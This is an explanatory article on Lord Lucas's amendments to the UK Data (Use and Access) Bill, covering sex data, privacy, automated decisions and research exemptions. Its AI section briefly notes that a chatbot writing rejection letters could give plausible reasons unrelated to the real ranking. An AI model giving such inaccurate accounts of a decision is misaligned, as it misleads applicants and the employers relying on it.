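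Of his three amendments, Amendment 8 offered the best solution. It allowed public bodies to use different meanings of "sex". Each could keep whatever data field suited its work, as long as it told the recipient what the field recorded.

### What the Supreme Court and Sullivan settled

The Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex. The Act bans discrimination and sets out when a service may admit only women or only men, so the ruling matters to any such service that wants to use an app to check who may enter. But as Vallance pointed out, the ruling concerned equality law. The judges did not decide what a passport should record or which public bodies need to know a person's sex.

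The government had published Sullivan's review by then. Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat, told peers that Sullivan had found statistics "utterly muddled" because public bodies had collected sex and gender identity in a single field. That finding supports Lucas's account of what had gone wrong, but it does not settle what to do about old records or whether a law on digital verification was the right place to start.

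Ludford also had the best reply to Vallance's reliance on existing law, pointing out that the duty to keep data accurate was about ten years old and the muddle had persisted throughout. Vallance answered that the data had been accurate "because there was a muddle about what was being collected". He presumably meant that a body which never specified biological sex had not recorded it wrongly. Ludford found this dismissive. Even on the kindest reading, he had accepted that a body could comply with the accuracy rule and still leave everyone else unsure what its data meant.

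### Privacy and the people in the records

The Gender Recognition Act 2004 lets a trans person obtain a gender recognition certificate, which changes their legal gender for many purposes and allows them to get a new birth certificate. The Act also makes it an offence, with exceptions, for people who learn of someone's gender history in an official capacity to reveal it. About 8,500 people held gender recognition certificates in 2025, according to the Conservative front bench in the Commons (Westminster Brief).

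Clement-Jones asked how a public body was supposed to establish the biological sex of someone whose birth certificate had changed. Vallance feared that a general rule would push public bodies to record biological sex when they did not need it, and so interfere with the right to a private life. He said that a French passport officer, for example, did not need to know it.

Viscount Hailsham, a Conservative, gave the example of a friend who had been born male, had fully transitioned and held a certificate. Her passport said "female". She was worried that it might have to say "male", and that she would then have to explain herself at every border to an official who saw a woman. Hailsham supported the court's ruling but thought it too early to legislate, and suggested that a Lords committee study the consequences first.

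Baroness Butler-Sloss, a former senior judge, sympathised but did not think the proposal raised these points, because it was only about collecting accurate data. Arbuthnot worried about an elderly woman in a care home who wants a woman to wash and dress her. If no document reliably shows a carer's sex, the home will probably fall back on the passport.

Both examples are fair. A single answer to "what sex is this person?" would fail one of the two women, because the care home has a reason to ask about biological sex and the border officer does not. The harm to Hailsham's friend would depend on who received the information, so a definition in a database need not hurt her if the rules control which checks can use it. Neither Lucas's amendments nor the later Conservative versions did much to set those rules.

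Vallance thought it "very unlikely" that people would use verification services in cases like the care home's. He expected people to use them to prove their age, address, qualifications or right to work. Ludford replied that the whole aim was an identity that people could reuse, which made wider uses likely. She seems right in the long run, although the uses Vallance named would probably come first.

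### A narrower version, without Lucas

Ministers tabled amendments in the Commons to remove all three of Lucas's additions. The Conservatives responded there on 7 May with new clause 21, which would have made public bodies correct their records of sex to a timetable. Sex Matters' *Briefing for data bill* (2025) supported the clause and warned that without it the bill would bring in "gender self-ID by the back door". Clement-Jones thought the clause seemed to require officials to go through every record they held. The government opposed it, and it failed.

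When the bill returned to the Lords on 12 May, Viscount Camrose, who led for the Conservatives, revived amendments 6 and 67 in a different form. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments* shows that he replaced Lucas's broad references to personal data with "sex data". He defined this as male or female, based on sex at birth, with a person's acquired gender as an additional entry where the law allowed it and a certificate recorded it.

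Camrose's versions were narrower than Lucas's, leaving out the names, addresses and ethnicity that Lucas had talked about in January. They were also more prescriptive. Lucas had left the definitions to ministers, whereas under Camrose's wording, people who had changed their passports without a certificate would have had no entry for their gender.

UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025) describes the removal of amendment 8, which would have helped the baby. The Lords agreed to the removal on 12 May without a contest, while the parties fought over the other two amendments.

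Vallance did promise that when public bodies shared information through the gateway, "it will be clear what that information represents", including for sex and gender. This was close to the first half of amendment 8, but the promise had no legal force of its own.

Camrose was not convinced that old data would suddenly become reliable, and put both of his versions to a vote. Peers backed the revised amendment 6 by 200 votes to 183 (Nick Lester, *Passports cannot be used to check biological sex says peer*, The Independent, 2025). They passed the revised dictionary by 164 to 152. Ludford voted for it, although her party had planned to abstain until the equality regulator finished its guidance on the court's ruling, and four other Liberal Democrats voted against. Lucas is not on the voting list in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Camrose had told the House that Lucas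 could not attend.

### How the exchange ended

On 14 May MPs voted by 367 to 98 to insist on removing amendment 6, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025). They also rejected the dictionary. UK Parliament's *Commons Insistence and Disagreement with Lords Amendments with Reasons* gives the formal reasons but little of the argument. MPs called the assessment of public bodies "not appropriate" and objected to the dictionary because it would cost public money, a ground on which the Lords usually give way.

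Bryant said more in the debate, accepting that some public databases held sex and gender in the same field. He said that if an organisation asked to verify someone's sex at birth, a public body must not answer with data that recorded gender more widely, and the verification company must not rely on such data. If the government found a public body passing off one as the other, it would "respond appropriately".

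That is roughly the rule Lucas wanted for sex, and Bryant believed that existing law already imposed it. The disagreement had narrowed to whether a public body should have to check its data before sharing it or answer for mistakes afterwards. Amendment 8 would have required the check. Without it, correcting an error depends largely on someone noticing it, and the person best placed to notice may be the one the app has turned away.

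The Conservatives did not force another vote on 19 May. The Liberal Democrats accepted the ministers' assurances, while another peer urged the government to settle the matter by regulation and avoid "more years of muddle" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). By 2 June, a minister was describing AI and copyright as the "single remaining issue" between the two Houses (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)).

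The bill became law that month without any of Lucas's three amendments. It kept the verification services, the trust framework and the gateway. It left the definitions to the standards work that Vallance had described in January, which was still going on in May. Vallance had also promised that before the gateway opened, the government would consider when a check needed information about biological sex and take this into account in a code of practice.

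## Views on artificial intelligence and digital policy

Lucas had been arguing about computer records since at least 2000. In the early years, he mostly wanted the government to collect fewer of them. According to a profile on the wiki of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, he described himself as a libertarian, could program and ran an e-commerce business.

### Surveillance, identity cards and filters

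In July 2000 Lucas warned that the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Bill, which dealt with the interception of communications, would let the government trawl through domestic internet traffic. The home secretary would have to renew each warrant every three months but could do so on grounds as broad as the country's economic well-being, which Lucas thought would cover football hooligans. In December 2001, when ministers wanted communications companies to keep records of their customers' traffic, he argued that a competent terrorist would hide and that the records would help catch only ordinary criminals. He said the accompanying code of practice would apply to about 100,000 networks, including his own "three or four computers".

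Lucas thought the Labour government's 2005 identity card scheme was too centralised, though he did not oppose identity cards in principle. He argued that if a clinic or a party conference checked cards at the door, the central register would record people's health and politics, and that face recognition and street cameras would let the state follow anyone. He also thought Parliament could not stop the technology. He wanted a regulator that worked from principles instead of detailed legislation and could decide where privacy began and ended. He was still asking for something similar 20 years later.

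In November 2012 he took a libertarian line on an Online Safety Bill, a separate measure from the Online Safety Act 2023. He sympathised with the worries about children but wanted the government to make filtering software easy for parents to install. He did not think internet providers were equipped to judge what was dangerous, and preferred "parental choice" to "imposition through an ISP". This relies on parents having the time and knowledge to set up a filter, and by his own account of school admissions, many don't.

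### Committee work and technical standards

Lucas sat on the Lords committee on digital skills from June 2014 to February 2015 and joined the one on democracy and digital technologies in June 2019, according to Parallel Parliament. He joined the Science and Technology Committee on 31 January 2024. Committees agree their reports collectively, so his own speeches are a better guide to his views.

In October 2024 he urged ministers to send "really good people" to the international conferences that set technical standards. He said Britain had led the world in telecoms when he was young but became irrelevant after it started sending "rubbish people". He gave no evidence that poor delegates had caused the decline. He also argued that good regulation would attract business to Britain, an unexpected position for a libertarian. He discussed standards again in April 2025, when peers debated his committee's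 report on engineering biology, the use of redesigned living things to make products (Parallel Parliament's *Engineering Biology (Science and Technology Committee Report)* (2025)).

In the October speech he also complained that scientists were "cuddled up" in a consensus about string theory and dark matter. He wanted more support for quantised inertia, a theory that few physicists accept. His willingness to challenge experts was more useful on government software, where published test results would let outsiders see whether a system worked.

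### Copilot and the rejected applicant

At the data Bill's second reading on 19 November 2024, Lucas told peers that he had asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, how to improve the Bill. Its suggestions included stronger privacy safeguards, more transparency, public consultation, impact assessments, support for small organisations and clearer definitions. Lucas said he was delighted to agree with "our future overlords" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024)).

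The list would suit almost any data bill, so the agreement is less striking than it sounds. The "overlords" line is the closest he came in his speeches on the Bill to the idea that AI might escape human control, but it was a joke and doesn't show whether he worried about it.

Lucas said that AI had made job applications so easy to write that employers were receiving far more of them, and that employers were using AI to assess them because nobody could read 500 applications to make a shortlist. He wanted employers to also use AI to tell every unsuccessful applicant why they had failed, as did the Better Hiring Institute, with which he was associated. He apologised to the many people whose emails he had not answered, and said he might do better "with a bit of AI".

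Software can now easily write hundreds of polite rejection letters, but making them accurate is harder. If one program ranks the applicants and a chatbot then writes the explanations, the chatbot can easily give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the ranking. An applicant who spends six months correcting the wrong weakness is worse off than one who heard nothing. Lucas's idea would work best where the software scores people against stated criteria and the letter reports the scores. Even then, employers may prefer to say nothing, because a candid letter could be used in a discrimination claim.

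### Challenging an automated decision

On 21 January 2025 Lucas again raised AI's mistakes, telling peers that it "can just invent things". He said it could also settle on whichever answer was easiest to find, ignore two-thirds of the evidence and fail to tell a reliable witness from an unreliable one. He and Lord Saatchi, the Conservative peer and advertising executive, had been looking at how the Lords could use AI to cope with the "huge information flows" it received, but he did not say what they had tried or whether it had worked. The faults he listed would matter a good deal in a legislature, because members who rely on a summary usually haven't read the material it omits.

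He was speaking in a debate on automated decision-making. The law at the time generally prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people by software alone. The data Bill kept this prohibition only for decisions that used sensitive data, such as a person's health, race or religion. Organisations could automate other decisions if they provided safeguards, including human intervention. Clement-Jones objected that this left people to enforce their own rights when they might not even know a machine had made the decision. *Briefing* (delli Santi, 2025), a paper for MPs by the campaign group Open Rights Group, instead recommended extending the existing rights to partly automated decisions.

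Lucas supported two linked amendments that would have required public authorities to publish information about their automated systems. Clement-Jones's amendment 34 covered each system's purpose, the data it used and what the authority had done to reduce its risks. Amendment 35, from the crossbencher Baroness Freeman of Steventon, would have added up-to-date results from realistic tests. Lucas said people would have to get used to automated processes and come to see them as "by and large fair", but would not trust a system unless they could understand and challenge it.

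The government already published records of some of its algorithms, and Freeman had read the latest batch. One described a system for finding exporters. It listed the methods used to test the system but gave no results, and referred readers to a web page she could not open. Another covered a trial of object-detection software in Cambridgeshire and gave the supplier's figure of 43.5 per cent for "average precision" (Parallel Parliament's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025)). Many readers would take this to mean the software was wrong more than half the time, but average precision does not measure that. Freeman wanted figures that people could use, such as how often a system reached the same result as a human assessor and whether it did worse for some groups.

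Vallance accepted that the records were not yet good enough. He said a new digital centre in government would offer departments a service to test models before release. Freeman asked whether the results would be public. Vallance replied that transparency was one of the existing principles, though he was "now trying to locate" it and could not. He said he expected to publish as much as possible.

Private tests would help a department decide what software to buy, but they would be little use to someone the software had turned down, so Freeman and Lucas had the stronger argument. Still, published test results can't show whether a particular decision was right. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, a person in the other 5 per cent needs an official who can review the decision and change it. Vallance said the data protection regulator's guidance already required the reviewer to have the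 "authority and competence" to do that.

Government policy required departments to publish the algorithm records, but the law did not. Camrose preferred to keep it that way so that the records could develop. Vallance then promised to require the regulator to produce a code of practice on AI and solely automated decisions, as an early priority once the Bill became law. Clement-Jones welcomed the promise and did not move amendment 34, so Freeman's addition had nothing to amend.

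Peers did vote on Camrose's amendment 26, which would have required AI used in automated decisions to have "due regard" to five principles from the previous government's white paper, including fairness, safety and redress. Camrose argued that a system could follow data protection principles and still break these five. Vallance could not think of an example, and Camrose did not give one. Clement-Jones liked the principles but feared that a second set would confuse the regulator.

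The amendment lost by 79 votes to 112. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists Lucas among the 70 Conservatives in favour. He voted with his front bench on an amendment he had not mentioned in his speech, so the vote is weak evidence of how much AI regulation he wanted.

### The public interest test for research

Earlier that day Lucas had spoken in favour of limiting how companies could use personal data for research they described as scientific. Data protection law gives scientific researchers more freedom than other organisations to reuse people's data. The Bill applied this freedom to any research that could "reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it was commercial. Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher, feared that AI companies would train their products on personal data without fresh consent and call it research. His amendment 14 would have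 required the research to be "in the public interest".

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's safety online, had asked ministers whether the exemption could cover experiments in keeping children hooked on a service. The government answered that the regulator could decide case by case. Lucas argued that a regulator needs "a standard against which to judge". He said that public interest was the established test in medicine and freedom of information, and that he had to meet it himself when he applied for pupil records.

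Vallance replied that the Bill's reasonableness test would already exclude much marketing and product development. He thought a further test would burden researchers and discourage work driven by curiosity, whose benefits cannot always be predicted and may take years to appear.

The regulator's guidance, which Colville read out, interprets the public interest broadly. It includes "the advancement of academic knowledge", which would probably cover most curiosity-driven research, and "more efficient or more effective products and services for the public", which many AI companies would say describes their own work (Parallel Parliament's *Report (1st Day)*). Vallance feared the test would hinder scientists and Colville hoped it would restrain companies, but it might have done less of either than they expected. Lucas praised the test for its flexibility, which companies could also have used.

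Peers passed the amendment by 258 to 138, with 160 Conservatives in favour, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The Commons removed it. On 12 May Colville returned with a definition of scientific research adapted from the Frascati Manual, an international guide to research statistics. His definition covered "creative and systematic work" that adds to knowledge, and required researchers to follow appropriate ethical, legal and professional standards.

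Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and working scientist, opposed the new version. He said his team had needed more than 18 months to get permission to reuse data from a Covid isolation ward, and that the body advising on such requests already considered the public interest. Clement-Jones replied that many of these controls were specific to health data. Vallance asked whether "creative" would rule out repeating another scientist's experiment, and whether "systematic", which means budgeted in the manual, would exclude unfunded work. He added that ministers could narrow the exemption later if companies abused it (Westminster Brief).

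Colville wanted the rule in the Bill because the regulator was dealing with only 12 per cent of data protection complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80 per cent. By the time it ruled, a company might already have trained a model on the data, and removing one person's information from a trained model is difficult. Vallance's power to tighten the rules later would not help someone whose data had already been used.

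The Lords backed Colville again, by 289 to 168. Two days later MPs rejected his definition by 304 to 68, according to Beyond the Vote, a site that tracks parliamentary votes. Their formal reason was that it "would not be appropriate" to restrict the meaning of scientific research in this way (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*), and the Bill became law without the definition.

Peers also debated AI companies' use of copyright works on 12 May. Lucas was absent that day, but his absence does not indicate his view on the issue.

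### A "data-based society"

Lucas wanted public bodies to make much more use of their data. On 28 January 2025, in a debate on managing valuable public data, he said that people talked about the NHS only because its records were already organised. He said that schools and universities had "huge amounts of data" on what worked in education but did nothing with it, and that the tax authority had unused information about careers. He also said that volunteers would help collect wildlife data, and that better figures could help ministers improve life in seaside towns. "We could become a data-based society," he told peers. He added that the data would need guarding, because it was "for our use" and not for general use.

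Clement-Jones agreed that public data was valuable but said the government had to balance sharing against individual rights and public trust. Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour peer, had argued more strongly for privacy a week earlier, in a debate on marketing companies that add other information to the electoral register. He called combining data "the weak point", because "that is when personal privacy disappears".

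Davies's warning also applies to Lucas's plan. School results alone are little help in judging whether a course led to a good career. Someone has to link them to tax records, and the linked file shows far more about each person than either record does alone. Researchers can remove the names, but a detailed enough history may still identify the person it describes.

Lucas had described the danger himself in the debates on identity cards, and in 2003 he called privacy "a terribly important part of being human". His later position conflicts with this less than it seems to, because he had feared a government that used records to watch particular people, and now he wanted researchers to use them to learn about schools, jobs and towns. But the same linked records could serve both purposes, so a great deal depends on who controls access.

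In the same day's debate, Lucas also proposed loosening the privacy rules on direct marketing, which financial firms had complained stopped them from giving customers useful warnings, for example about pensions. He suggested weighing the harm of an unwanted message against the harm of saying nothing. Vallance replied that firms could already send neutral, factual messages, and that the financial regulator was consulting on better support for customers. Lucas thought that a message telling people they would lose out unless they acted was bound to count as marketing, but he withdrew the amendment and left the government to work on the issue.

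Lucas disliked junk mail, and in 2005 he told peers that he used about 15 different names to find out who was passing on his details without permission. People can sometimes protect themselves from marketers this way, but they can't give the tax authority a false name or refuse to send it their records, so the law has to protect them. Lucas's speech on the data-based society did not say what the law should require.
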